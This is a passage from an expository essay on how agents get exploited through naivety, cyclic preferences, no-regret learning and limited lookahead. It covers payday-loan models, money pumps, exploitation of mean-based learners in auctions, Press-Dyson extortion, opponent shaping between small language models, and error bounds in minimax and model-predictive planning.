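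Eliaz and Spiegler call the single free game the "imaginary" action and the eleven games the "real" one. The two sides are effectively betting on what the visitor will do, and each expects to win. In the general model, fairly sophisticated customers get a contract that commits them to what they wanted at the outset, while more naive customers get exploitative contracts, which extract more than they were willing to pay when they signed. The seller's profit rises with the customer's naivety. Englmaier, Fahn and Schwarz (2017), in *Long-Term Employment Relations When Agents are Present Biased*, find a similar pair of imaginary and real actions in employment, where naive workers plan to choose one contract later but end up choosing another.

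The casino loses no money by not knowing a visitor's type, since each visitor picks the offer the casino would have made if it had known. *Long-Term Contracting with Time-Inconsistent Agents* (2021) proves a similar result for long-term contracts. If the firm thinks it may face either a sophisticated customer or a naive one, every type gets the contract a fully informed firm would have offered.

Competition does not necessarily protect naive customers either. *Exploiting Naïvete about Self-Control* (Heidhues and Kőszegi, 2010) models lenders that compete until they make no profit. A borrower receives c in period 0 and repays q in period 1 and r in period 2. Repaying x in one period imposes a burden k(x), which rises faster than x. At the outset the borrower wants to maximize c − k(q) − k(r), but in period 1 it will minimize k(q) + βk(r). It believes its β is β̂, which may be too high.

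For example, with β = 0.5 and k(x) = 0.2x + 0.1x², a borrower that knows its β takes a loan of 8 and commits to repaying 4 in each period. Each repayment is a burden of 2.4, so its net gain is 3.2. A borrower that overestimates its β gets a loan of 13 with two ways to repay it: about 7.63 in period 1 and nothing later, or 4 in period 1 and 9 in period 2. It expects to take the first option and gain 13 − 7.35 = 5.65. In period 1, however, the perceived burden of the second option is 2.4 + 0.5 × 9.9 = 7.35, the same as that of the first. The borrower is indifferent, so the lender needs at most a trivial inducement to make it defer. If it defers, its actual gain is 13 − 2.4 − 9.9 = 0.7.

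Even a tiny overestimate of β causes this loss. The lender sets the terms so that the borrower is indifferent at its true β of 0.5, so a borrower that believes its β is 0.501 expects to repay early. Underestimating β does no harm in the model. Competition returns the lenders' later profit to the borrower as a larger loan, whereas sellers in the switching-cost example returned theirs as an early discount. The borrower would be better off borrowing less.

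Heidhues and Kőszegi point out that the borrower is worse off even by its period-1 preferences, because it has more debt to repay. In the example, its perceived burden in period 1 is 7.35, compared with 2.4 + 0.5 × 2.4 = 3.6 for the sophisticated borrower.

Heidhues and Kőszegi propose banning disproportionate penalties for deferring small amounts. If the borrower can shift any part of its repayment at a single interest rate, a small error about β leads to only a small error about repayment. They compare this ban with American rules from 2008 and 2009 that restricted prepayment penalties on mortgages and certain credit-card charges. Opponents said such rules would reduce lending. Lending also falls in the model, but borrowers benefit because they had been borrowing too much. Very naive borrowers may still badly mispredict their repayment under a single interest rate, so the proposal might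 also need an interest cap for them.

The model assumes that real borrowers misjudge themselves in this way. Heidhues and Kőszegi cite a 2007 study by Paige Skiba and Jeremy Tobacman, who found that most payday borrowers default, but only after paying significant costs to keep the loan going. A borrower who expected to default would have done better to stop paying sooner. In their calibrations, Skiba and Tobacman could explain the delay only by assuming that borrowers were partially naive about their own inconsistency.

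### A horizon that moves

An agent that does not discount can also abandon its plans if its horizon moves. In round 0 of the supplier contract, an agent with k = 5 sees rounds 0 to 4 and plans to accept in all of them, for a total of 5. In round 1 it also sees the charge in round 5, so it leaves and pays 3. It has abandoned its plan after one round, and what Kroer and Sandholm call the hypothetical play, on which it based its decision to sign, never takes place.

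At round 0, the agent gives round 4 full weight and round 5 none. At round 1, it weights them equally. The relative weight of two rounds changes as they approach, as it does with quasi-hyperbolic discounting. An agent that always plans to the same date, and so looks fewer rounds ahead as the date gets closer, does not have this problem.

A moving horizon can also make an agent wait forever. Suppose a prize grows by 1 each period until the agent takes it. An agent that looks three periods ahead plans to take the prize three periods from now, when it will be largest within that horizon. Each period the agent makes the same plan again, so it never takes the prize as long as the prize keeps growing.

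Sophistication is harder to achieve here than in the loan, where the borrower could see both repayments from the start and so could predict that it would defer. The agent with k = 5 can't predict that it will leave in round 1, because it will leave over a charge it can't yet see. It may know that it will replan, but not what the new plan will be. If it knew about the charge but gave it no weight, it could predict its exit, value signing at 1 − 3 = −2, and refuse.

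### Money pumps

Some agents change course repeatedly even though their preferences stay fixed. In an example from *Money-Pump Arguments*, set in 1955, a dean has offered a candidate a full professorship at $5,000 (contract A). The alternatives are an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) and an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). The candidate prefers A to B and B to C, because the extra prestige is worth a small cut in pay, but prefers C to A because C pays much more. These preferences are *cyclic*. The dean lets the candidate exchange A for C, then C for B, then B for A, charging $20 each time. The candidate prefers each new contract to the old one, but ends up back with A, $60 poorer. This is a *money pump*, and philosophers use such cases to argue that cyclic preferences are irrational.

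The candidate considered each trade as if it were the only one. A naive plan would not necessarily help. For each of the three contracts, there is another that the candidate prefers, so it might reasonably plan to stop at B. But once it had B, it would pay to exchange it for A.

Backward induction stops this pump. The candidate foresees that if it accepted B, it would trade B for A at the end and would have paid to end up with A. It would rather keep C, so it makes the first trade and then stops. The argument can show something about rationality only if the candidate knows the whole sequence of offers in advance, since losing to someone who knows more is not a sign of irrationality.

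Rabinowicz (2000), in *Money Pump with Foresight*, found that the exploiter can get around this defence by repeating any offer the agent refuses. Suppose the exploiter makes three offers in total and only the trade from B to A costs money. The agent will accept the last offer whatever it holds, because it always prefers the next contract in the cycle. Working backward, it will accept the second offer too. If it accepts the first offer, it ends with A minus the payment, and if it refuses, it ends with B. It prefers A minus the payment, so it makes all three trades and pays to get back the contract it started with.

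This reasoning assumes that after mistakenly refusing the first offer, the agent would still choose rationally and expect to keep doing so. An agent that expected one mistake to lead to others might predict a different ending and refuse that offer. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, avoid the problem by reversing the order of the offers and ending the game as soon as the agent accepts one. The exploiter first lets the agent pay to keep A. If the agent refuses, it can exchange A for B, and if it refuses again, it can exchange A for C. The agent would take C at the last offer, so at the second it would take B, which it prefers to C. The first offer is therefore a choice between A minus the payment and B, and the agent pays. Every move that is rational by backward induction ends the game, so the argument does not depend on what the agent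 would do after a mistake.

An agent that considers only the current offer does better in this upfront pump. It refuses to give money away, refuses to trade A for the less attractive B, and then gets C for free. The table shows the final result for each pump when only the trade into A costs money.

| Money pump | Agent considers only the current offer | Agent uses backward induction |
|---|---|---|
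| Standard | A minus payment | C |
| Repeated offers | A minus payment | A minus payment |
| Upfront | C | A minus payment |

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz also extend the upfront pump so that the agent pays more than a million dollars. Each offer costs one cent more than the one that would follow it, and the agent always prefers the current offer to the next by more than a cent. The agent accepts the first offer because it correctly predicts what it would do at every later one.

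One objection is that paying at the first offer is rational, since the agent cannot make its later self keep A. *Money-Pump Arguments* accepts this but replies that the argument targets the agent's cyclic preferences, which are the reason its later self would not keep A. Another objection is that the agent might dislike paying for A when it could have kept it for free, and count that as a different and worse outcome than simply having A at a lower salary. The reply is that if agents could redescribe outcomes without restriction, any sequence of choices would count as rational.

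A resolute agent could decide at the start to keep A and refuse every offer. At the last offer it would have to turn down C, even though it prefers C to A and no further trades would follow. *Money-Pump Arguments* rejects resolute choice on the grounds that a choice should depend only on the options still open. A forum post titled *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* objects to the assumption that agents ignore their past choices. An agent that could stick to its plan would not lose any money, whether or not resolute choice is rational.

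The upfront pump also works only if the agent believes the later offers will come. In the million-dollar version, the agent has to expect about a hundred million of them. If it suspects the exploiter will give up after the first refusal, it has a good reason to refuse and keep A.

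## How a patient opponent exploits a learning algorithm

The candidate in the money pump knew its own preferences and which offers would follow. A learning algorithm typically starts without such knowledge and favours actions that have produced high payoffs so far. An opponent who knows how the algorithm learns can use early payoffs to steer its later choices, much as the supplier did with its early payments. This can work even against algorithms with a mathematical guarantee of good performance, because of the benchmark the guarantee uses.

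### What regret measures

Suppose an algorithm chooses among k actions in each of T rounds. Let rₜ(i) be the payoff that action i would bring in round t, and aₜ the action the algorithm takes. Its *external regret* is

maxᵢ Σₜ rₜ(i) − Σₜ rₜ(aₜ),

the total payoff of the best single action in hindsight minus the algorithm's own total. For a no-regret learner, expected external regret grows more slowly than T, so the average per round goes to zero.

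*Swap regret* sets a higher standard:

max over π of Σₜ [rₜ(π(aₜ)) − rₜ(aₜ)].

Here π is a rule that names a replacement for each action, such as "play Mid wherever you played Right, and change nothing else". Swap regret is the most that any such rule would have added to the total. It is never smaller than external regret, because a rule may replace every action with the same one.

Many standard no-regret learners are also *mean-based*, a term from *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017). A mean-based learner rarely plays an action whose past total payoff is clearly behind another's. Formally, let Sₜ(i) be the total payoff action i would have earned up to round t. The learner plays i with probability at most γ whenever Sₜ(i) < Sₜ(j) − γT for some other action j, where γ goes to zero as the number of rounds T grows.

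*The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) uses one such learner, *exponential weights*, as a main example. When payoffs lie between 0 and 1, it plays each action with a probability proportional to (1 + ε) raised to the action's tally. With ε = 0.1, an action 100 points ahead of another is almost 14,000 times as likely to be played. With a well-chosen ε, the average regret over T rounds with k actions is at most 2√(ln k / T), which is about 0.02 for three actions and 10,000 rounds.

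External regret measures how much more a learner could have earned with another action, holding the opponent's moves fixed. This can be badly misleading if the opponent reacts. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, suppose each player earns 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a player who defects on a cooperator earns 5 and the cooperator earns 0. Suppose also that the opponent always copies the learner's previous move. A learner that always cooperates earns 3 per round, but defecting against the same cooperative moves would have earned 5, so its regret is 2 per round. A learner that always defects earns only about 1 per round and has almost no regret. Any no-regret learner that picks single moves must end up defecting nearly all the time, because defection earns more against either move.

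Such a learner gives up some payoff now to find out which actions are good, but it is myopic in that it doesn't model how its behaviour changes the opponent's next offers. Okumura (2026), in *Robust Learning with Private Information*, criticises external regret for ignoring this effect and points to an alternative, policy regret, which compares the learner's payoff with what it would have earned under another policy if the opponent had reacted to that policy. Useful guarantees on policy regret generally require a restriction on the opponent, such as limited memory.

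### Free at first, then overpriced

Braverman and colleagues studied a seller who offers one item per round to a single buyer. The buyer's value for the item changes randomly each round, and the buyer chooses its bids with a learning algorithm. The setting resembles online advertising, where search engines rarely publish how they set minimum prices, so even the only bidder for a keyword has to learn them.

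In their example, the item is worth 1/4 to the buyer with probability 1/2, 1/2 with probability 1/4, and 1 with probability 1/4, so its average value is 1/2. A seller who posts the same price every round earns at most 1/4 per round, and a price of 1/4, 1/2 or 1 achieves this.

The seller can do better by letting the buyer bid either 0 or 1. A bid of 0 gets nothing and costs nothing, while a bid of 1 gets the item, which is free in the first half of the game and costs 1 in the second half. Suppose the game has 1,200 rounds. For each possible value of the item, the buyer keeps a tally of what bidding 1 would have earned, and bids 1 as long as that tally is not below zero.

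| Value of the item | Tally after 600 free rounds | Change per round afterwards | Buyer stops bidding 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 150 | −3/4 | after round 800 |
| 1/2 | 300 | −1/2 | at the end |
| 1 | 600 | 0 | at the end |

From round 601 to 800, the buyer always pays 1, which earns the seller 200. In the remaining 400 rounds, the buyer buys only when its value is 1/2 or 1. This happens half the time and earns the seller another 200. The seller's total of 400 is more than the 300 that the best fixed price would have earned.

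The buyer keeps an average surplus of 150. It would have kept 300 if it had taken the free items and then refused to pay more than the item's value. Its regret is still zero. When the item is worth 1/4, the buyer breaks even over the whole game. Always bidding 0 would also have broken even, and always bidding 1 would have done worse. When the item is worth 1/2, the buyer again breaks even, as it would have by always bidding 0 or always bidding 1. External regret does not count the buyer's failure to buy early and stop in time, because no single bid could have matched that policy.

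Braverman and colleagues prove that with more possible bids, for any ε > 0, a seller facing a mean-based buyer can earn at least a fraction 1 − ε of the total value of the items, apart from an amount that becomes negligible per round. In the example, the seller earns nearly 600. The seller makes each bid a bargain for one period and overpriced in a later one, and times these periods so that the buyer purchases in every round but ends up with almost no surplus. The seller does not need to know the distribution of values or which mean-based algorithm the buyer uses.

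The seller can fix all the prices before the first round without watching the buyer, so the buyer's purchases don't cause the later price increase. The seller chooses this schedule because it can predict how a mean-based buyer will respond, and the buyer's mistake is to treat past low prices as a reason to keep buying.

The buyer could partly protect itself by never bidding more than the item is worth to it, but the seller can still earn 350 in the example. The seller always accepts a bid of 1/2, and after round 400 it also accepts a bid of 1/4, charging the amount bid in each case. When the item is worth 1, the buyer has a tally of 200 for the higher bid by round 400. From then on, the lower bid earns 3/4 per round while the higher bid earns 1/2, so the lower bid needs the remaining 800 rounds to catch up. During those rounds, the buyer keeps paying 1/2 when it could pay 1/4.

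In *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers*, Cai, Weinberg and colleagues extended the result on near-total extraction to any number of mean-based buyers. Their seller first repeats an ordinary auction, which teaches buyers to bid in a certain way, and then adds surcharges. They call the auction "fairly impractical" and don't intend it as a guide to practice. Both papers cite a study of bidding on Bing that found behaviour largely consistent with no-regret learning. That makes the model's buyers plausible, but low regret alone doesn't show that the bidders were mean-based or that anyone exploited them this way.

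### The leader who switches halfway

The same thing can happen in a small game with no random values. Hartline takes an example from *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*. A leader chooses Up or Down, and a mean-based learner chooses Left, Mid or Right. Each cell gives the leader's payoff and then the learner's, and ε is a small positive number.

| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, ε | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
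| Down | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The leader wants to play Down against Right, for a payoff of 2. But a learner who expects Down prefers Mid, which gives the leader −2. If the leader commits to playing Up with probability p, the learner's best response is Mid when p is below 1/2, Right when p is between 1/2 and 1/(1 + ε), and Left when p is higher. When the learner plays Right, the leader earns −2p + 2(1 − p) = 2 − 4p, which is at most 0 because p is at least 1/2. Left gives the leader 0, so the Stackelberg value is 0.

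The leader plays Up against the mean-based learner for the first half of the game and Down for the second half. Suppose ε = 0.1 and there are 1,000 rounds. If we ignore the few rounds in which the tallies are nearly tied, the game goes as follows.

| Rounds | Leader | Learner | Leader's payoff per round | Tallies at the end (Left, Mid, Right) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | Up | Left | 0 | 50, −500, 0 |
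| 501–550 | Down | Left | 0 | 0, −450, 0 |
| 551–1,000 | Down | Right | 2 | −450, 0, 0 |

While the leader plays Up, Left slowly gains a small lead and Mid falls far behind. Once the leader switches to Down, Left loses its lead within 50 rounds and the learner moves to Right. Mid is the best response from round 501 on and gains a point every round, but it needs the rest of the game to recover from its poor start. The leader earns 2 × 450 = 900, or 0.9 per round. As ε shrinks and the game gets longer, the leader's average approaches 1.

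The learner ends with 0, the same as in the Stackelberg outcome, so here the leader's extra profit doesn't reduce the learner's payoff below its Stackelberg level. But the learner could have earned a total of 550 by playing Mid from round 501, which would have left the leader with −1,000.

The leader can plan all of this because the tallies largely determine what a mean-based learner will do next. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* treats finding the best plan as a steering problem, in which the leader's moves shift the tallies from one region to another and the learner's action depends on the region. The paper does not give a general solution to this problem.

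### Which learners are safe

The mean-based learner played Right in the last 450 rounds, when Mid would have earned 1 more each time, so its swap regret is at least 450, or 0.45 per round. A no-swap-regret learner can't keep making this mistake. As Hartline explains, it judges each action by the payoffs from the rounds in which it played that action. When it switches to Right, it starts a new record in which Mid immediately does better, and the bad results Mid would have had in the first half no longer matter.

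This protection holds in every repeated game with a fixed payoff table. Across the rounds in which the learner plays some action b, the frequencies of the leader's actions form a mixture. If swap regret is low, b must be close to a best response to that mixture. The Stackelberg value is by definition the most the leader can earn from any mixture when the learner best-responds to it. The leader therefore earns no more than that value on average in the rounds with b, apart from a small error, and the same applies to every other action.

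Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour showed how to build a no-swap-regret learner out of ordinary no-regret learners, one for each of the k actions. In the simplest version, the bound on average regret is k times that of an ordinary learner, so reaching the same guarantee takes k² times as many rounds. A better version takes about k times as many.

The guarantee can also take a long time to have any practical effect. In another of Hartline's examples, the leader gets 1 if it plays Up and the learner plays Left, and 0 otherwise. The learner gets 0.01 for playing Right against Up, and 0 otherwise. The Stackelberg value is 0. But a learner with an average regret of only 0.005 may play Left when the leader plays Up half the time, which gives the leader 0.5 per round.

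Even an ordinary no-regret learner is safe in two kinds of game. One is a game in which the learner has only two actions. A swap rule can then replace the first action with the second, the second with the first, or both. The gain from making both replacements is the sum of the gains from making each alone, and each of those equals what the learner would have gained by playing one action throughout. Low external regret therefore guarantees low swap regret.

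The buyer in the pricing example lost out even though it chose between just two bids. The two-action result doesn't apply because the buyer's value for the item changes from round to round. A complete plan specifies a bid for each of three values, so the buyer has eight plans to choose from. Braverman and colleagues found a different remedy, an algorithm that also has low regret for not having bid as if the item were worth less. In the example, when the item is worth 1/2, the buyer would have gained 200 instead of nothing by following its own policy for a value of 1/4 and stopping after round 800. If the buyer uses the improved algorithm, the seller can earn no more in the long run than with the best fixed price.

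The other safe case is a constant-sum game, in which the two payoffs always add up to the same number. A no-regret learner does about as well as its best response to the leader's average play. Since one side's gain is the other's loss, this keeps the leader at or below its Stackelberg value. The supplier contract is a constant-sum game, so if an agent faced it thousands of times and used a no-regret learner to decide which round to leave in, the supplier could not make a lasting average profit.

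### A private value that never changes

In Braverman and colleagues' model, the buyer draws a new value each round, so the seller gains nothing by learning the last one. Okumura considers a buyer with a fixed private value. In this case, every algorithm with no external regret can be exploited, including those with no swap regret.

Suppose the item is worth either 0.2 or 0.3 to the buyer, with equal probability. A seller that has to set one price for the whole game charges 0.2, which both types of buyer will pay. A price of 0.3 would bring in only 0.15 on average. The buyer with the higher value keeps 0.1 per round because the seller doesn't know which type it faces.

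A seller who can change its price starts by charging 0.25. A buyer with a value of 0.2 loses 0.05 each time it buys, and a buyer with a value of 0.3 forgoes 0.05 each time it doesn't. If the buyer's regret over 10,000 such rounds is at most 100, the low-value type buys at most 2,000 times and the high-value type buys at least 8,000 times, so the seller can tell them apart. For the rest of the game, the seller charges the low-value type 0.19 or the high-value type 0.29, and the buyer learns to accept because it still gains 0.01 per round. The high-value buyer ends up with about a tenth of what it would have kept under a single price.

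A buyer that uses a low-regret algorithm reveals its value to the seller. To have low regret against every possible sequence of prices, the algorithm has to respond almost optimally whenever a price stays the same for long enough, and the optimal response depends on the buyer's value. Okumura proves that an adaptive seller can use this to push the long-run payoff of every type of buyer to zero.

This is consistent with the swap-regret result, which limits the leader to its Stackelberg value but assumes that the leader already knows the learner's payoffs. A seller who knows that the item is worth 0.3 to the buyer has a Stackelberg value of 0.3, so it can already capture the item's full value to the buyer. A no-swap-regret buyer prevents the seller from earning more than that, but doesn't prevent the seller from learning what the item is worth to the buyer.

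A patient seller can also exploit some algorithms that learn well when prices follow a stable pattern but don't have low external regret. One such algorithm tries every action a set number of times and then sticks to the one that did best. The seller only has to wait until the buyer has settled on an action and then raise the price.

### A test with a permanent exit

Okumura's proposed defence is to treat the stability of the seller's terms as a hypothesis, test it continually, and stop trading for good if the test fails. The simpler of two versions has three phases:

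1. The buyer tries every action equally often, regardless of its value. It picks the action with the best average payoff and estimates how often that action obtains the item and at what price, with a margin of error for each.
2. It repeats this action and keeps making new estimates. As long as they are compatible with the old ones, it continues.
3. If the old and new ranges for either quantity no longer overlap, it opts out permanently.

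A seller who wants to charge buyers different prices must first learn how much each one values the item. In phase 1, all buyers behave the same way, so the seller learns nothing about their values. In phase 2, it may discover who values the item more, but by then a noticeable change in the terms would end the trade, and the seller would lose all later revenue. So it has to choose its terms using only its initial beliefs, like a seller that sets its terms once. In the example, it charges about 0.2, and the high-value buyer keeps its 0.1.

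Okumura proves two guarantees for a sufficiently long game. If the seller's terms come from a fixed distribution, the buyer's average payoff approaches that of its best action. If the seller adapts the terms to maximize revenue, each type of buyer gets at least as much in the long run as it would under the revenue-maximizing terms for a one-time sale. The second guarantee is weak for a buyer with a low value, which may get nothing in either the long game or the one-time sale.

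In a game of a million rounds, the simple version explores by trying each action about 24,000 times. A refined version needs only 1,000 trials of each action. It then gradually eliminates the worse ones while monitoring the terms of whichever action it is using. Under stable terms, its total shortfall grows roughly with √T, the best possible rate up to logarithmic factors.

The defence has two weaknesses. First, the proof compares a seller with perfectly stable terms to one that maximizes revenue and knows the buyer's algorithm, but a seller that raised its price because its costs had gone up would also trigger the exit, and both sides would lose all their future gains from trade. Second, the buyer has to be able to commit to leaving. After a price increase from 0.2 to 0.29, the high-value buyer would still gain 0.01 per round by staying, so a buyer that reconsidered at that point would stay,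 and a seller that expected this would raise the price.

The model also assumes that opting out is free, which is not true of the supplier contract. An agent that spent several rounds of that contract establishing a baseline would already have lost money by the time its test detected a change. The test is therefore better suited to repeated trades that the agent can stop at any time than to commitment traps.

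### Extortion in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson showed how a player in the repeated prisoner's dilemma can exploit a learner without changing strategy. The player follows a rule, based only on the last round, that enforces a fixed linear relationship between the two players' average payoffs. *A Predictive Strategy for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2020) describes a version that earns twice as much above a threshold as its opponent does.

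With the payoffs used earlier, and a threshold of 1 (the payoff for mutual defection), the extortioner can follow these rules:

- After both players cooperated, cooperate with probability 8/9.
- After cooperating while the other defected, cooperate with probability 1/2.
- After defecting while the other cooperated, cooperate with probability 1/3.
- After both defected, defect.

If X is the extortioner's long-run average payoff and Y is the other player's, then X − 1 = 2(Y − 1), whatever the other player does. The table shows the results when the other player cooperates at random with a fixed frequency.

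| How often the other player cooperates | Extortioner's average | Other player's average |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Half the time | 2.47 | 1.74 |
| Always | 3.50 | 2.25 |

A player that makes small changes to its strategy and keeps those that raise its payoff will move down the table. Each step raises its payoff but raises the extortioner's by more. It ends up always cooperating and gets 2.25, instead of the 3 it would get if both players cooperated. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) notes that Press and Dyson's "evolutionary" opponent can be any player that learns and adapts.

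The outcome, however, depends on what the learner adjusts. A no-regret learner that picks single moves ends up defecting, for the reason given earlier, and it and the extortioner then earn 1 each. A learner can be extorted only if it accounts for the fact that cooperating makes the extortioner cooperate more often later. In this respect, the victim of extortion looks further ahead than the no-regret learner, and it earns more than twice as much.

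More foresight doesn't necessarily help the victim either. If the extortioner will never change its strategy, full cooperation is the best response, and a perfectly rational player would also accept 2.25. *Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2021) contrasts the payoff-climbing player with one that has a theory of mind, meaning that it infers what the other player is trying to do. This second player can refuse to cooperate until it gets better terms. Refusing lowers its own payoff by 1.25 per round and the extortioner's by 2.50. But this only works if the extortioner notices the refusal and can still change its strategy.

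People seem to resist extortion to some degree. *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2015) describes an earlier experiment by Hilbe and colleagues, in which people played against either an extortionate strategy or a generous one. The extortionate strategy earned more than its opponents, but they cooperated with it only half as often as others did with the generous strategy, which earned more overall. One possible explanation in the paper is that the subjects didn't have enough time to learn how the extortioner would respond.

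Extortioners also do badly against each other. If both enforce the rule above, then X − 1 = 2(Y − 1) and Y − 1 = 2(X − 1), so both earn 1. This helps explain why extortion doesn't last in a population whose members all play one another. Adami and Hintze (2012), in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, found that such strategies evolve into less coercive ones, and *From extortion to generosity* (2013) found that evolution favours generous strategies. Extortion does better when the two players come from separate populations, such as a platform and its customers, because extortioners then never meet each other.

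### Opponents that learn how to exploit

Press and Dyson derived their strategies with algebra, and the sellers' strategies in the auction models came from theorems. *Opponent shaping* lets an algorithm find such strategies through its own training. An early method from 2018, Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), accounts for the opponent's next learning step when updating the agent. When two LOLA agents played the repeated prisoner's dilemma, they learned tit for tat, the strategy that copies the opponent's last move. But LOLA requires knowledge of the opponent's learning rule. It is also somewhat myopic, because it accounts only for the agent's effect on the opponent's next update.

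Later methods treat the opponent's whole course of learning as one long game. Garcia Segura and colleagues adapted this approach to language models in the "shaper" experiment mentioned earlier. Both players were copies of a small model, Gemma 2 with two billion parameters, and chose each move by producing a single letter. They played five episodes of 20 rounds each. The ordinary learner updated its weights after every episode to increase its payoff in that episode. The shaper updated only after all five, to increase its total payoff over the 100 rounds. Its prompt also included a running count of how often each combination of moves had occurred, which provided indirect evidence of how its partner was changing.

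The shaper thus had a longer horizon than its partner and a record of the partner's learning. It could accept a poor result in one episode if this made the partner easier to exploit in the next. Garcia Segura and colleagues report that the shaper exploited its partner in the prisoner's dilemma, in Chicken, where each player wants the other to give way, and in matching pennies, where one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ.

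Matching pennies is a constant-sum game, so a no-regret learner would have been safe in the long run. The ordinary learner used proximal policy optimization, a common reinforcement learning method, and evidently didn't have that protection in practice. A developer therefore can't assume that an agent is safe in a constant-sum game just because it learns from its results.

Shaping can also benefit both sides. In the stag hunt, two players do best if both hunt a stag, but a player who hunts a hare gets a smaller reward for certain. The shaper guided its partner toward outcomes better for both in this game and in a cooperative variant of the prisoner's dilemma.

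In these experiments, the partner's weights changed between episodes in response to the shaper's behaviour. An opponent can't exploit an agent with fixed weights in this way, although the agent may still adapt to what it reads during a conversation. The players also couldn't reason before they chose, so the results don't show whether a larger model that could think about its partner's motives would be as easy to shape.

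## How lookahead search works and where it fails

A search program works out what could follow from each move, whereas a no-regret learner scores an action by what it would have earned in the past. An opponent therefore can't mislead a search program just by making the early rounds generous. The program's weak point is the leaf evaluation, which estimates the value of the positions where the search stops.

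### Minimax to a fixed depth

The standard search method for games in which one side's gain is the other's loss is *minimax*. It applies backward induction to the part of the tree that the program can examine. Suppose the program has three moves, the opponent has three replies to each, and the program looks two moves ahead. It generates the nine resulting positions and gives each a leaf evaluation, where higher numbers are better for the program.

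| Program's move | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Value passed back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| C | 8 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The opponent will pick the reply that is worst for the program, so each move is worth the lowest number in its row. The program plays A, which has the highest of these values. B could lead to a position worth 9, but only if the opponent makes a mistake. After the opponent replies, the program searches again from the new position, which may show that the rating of 4 was too high.

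A search of depth k has bᵏ leaves if each position has b moves. Chess positions average about 35 legal moves, so a search four moves deep has about 1.5 million leaves, and a search eight moves deep has over two trillion.

*Alpha-beta pruning* skips leaves that can't change the decision. In the example, the program first finds that A is worth 4. Reply 1 to B leads to a position worth 2, so B can't be worth more than 2, and the program ignores the other two replies. It drops C after reply 2 for the same reason. It has evaluated six leaves instead of nine and still plays A. With the best possible ordering of moves, the number of leaves falls to

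b^⌈k/2⌉ + b^⌊k/2⌋ − 1,

where the brackets mean rounding k/2 up and down. This is 5 in the example and about three million for eight moves of chess. Good ordering therefore lets a program search about twice as deep for the same effort, but the cost still grows exponentially.

The supplier contract takes far less computation to search than chess. Leaving ends the contract, so it can end in only seven ways. A program could easily examine all seven, whereas a chess program has to rely on its leaf evaluations.

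### How much a wrong leaf evaluation can cost

*Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2024), by Dimitri Bertsekas, studies planning with limited lookahead and estimated leaf values. There is a standard limit on how much a planner of this kind can lose. Suppose every leaf evaluation is within ε of the position's true value, meaning what a perfect player would get from there on. The leaf is k steps away, so discounting shrinks the error to at most γᵏε in the current decision. If the planner overrates one move by this amount and underrates the best move by the same amount, it can choose a move that is worse by up to 2γᵏε. If it does this at every step, its total loss is

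2γᵏε(1 + γ + γ² + …) = 2γᵏε / (1 − γ).

The table shows this bound for γ = 0.9 and ε = 1.

| Lookahead depth k | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 18.0 |
| 5 | 11.8 |
| 20 | 2.4 |

These are worst cases. If the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, the discounted total cannot exceed 10, so the bound is not useful until k reaches 7.

With γ = 0.9, halving the leaf error reduces the bound as much as searching about seven steps deeper. With γ = 0.99, the equivalent is about 69 steps. This supports the approach in *Learned Terminal Costs for Short-Horizon Model Predictive Control of Autonomous Trucks* (2026), which keeps the horizon short and trains a model to estimate all costs beyond it. The paper also cites Bertsekas's claim that even a few steps of lookahead correct much of the error in this estimate. That may be true in many applications, but the bound doesn't show it when γ is close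 to 1. At γ = 0.99, five steps lower the bound by only about 5%.

Without discounting, searching deeper doesn't shrink the bound on the loss, and the errors add up. *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (2026) derives a bound of 2Nε for a planner that looks one step ahead at each of N steps. In the supplier contract, the k = 1 agent counts everything beyond its window as zero, which is wrong by up to 14, so ε = 14. Over six rounds, the bound is 2 × 6 × 14 = 168, although the agent loses only 9.

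The discounted bound assumes that the planner has an exact model of each move's outcome and reward, and that it finds the best plan within its horizon. *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (2020) allows for errors in both the model and the optimization. *Blending MPC & Value Function Approximation for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2020) also studies planning with an approximate model. If the model's reward for each step is off by up to α, this adds up to α(1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ) to the error in the value of a k-step plan. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, that is 0.10 for one step, 0.41 for five and 0.88 for twenty. Looking further ahead therefore makes the result depend less on the leaf evaluation and more on the model.

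### When the model is wrong

An agent with a bad model can do worse with a long planning horizon than with a short one. Suppose an agent can take 1 now or choose one of ten investments. Each investment pays nothing now and has a 0.2 probability of paying 3 next period, for an average of 0.6. The agent doesn't know these odds and has tried each investment twice.

If the agent looks one step ahead, it takes the 1. If it looks two steps ahead, it compares the 1 with each investment's average payoff over two trials. An investment that paid at least once appears to be worth at least 1.5. Each investment has a 36% chance of paying at least once, and there is a 99% chance that at least one of the ten does. The agent therefore almost always picks an investment that was lucky in its trials, and earns 0.6 on average. With a hundred trials of each investment, it would rarely make this mistake.

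*The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) explains this as overfitting, or fitting a decision to chance patterns in the data. A longer horizon allows more policies to look optimal, so a bad one is more likely to look best by chance. Suppose there are 10 states with 2 actions each, and the agent knows the rewards but has to estimate where its actions lead. With a discount factor of 0, only one policy can be optimal, barring ties. With a discount factor close enough to 1, at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies could be optimal, depending on the estimates.

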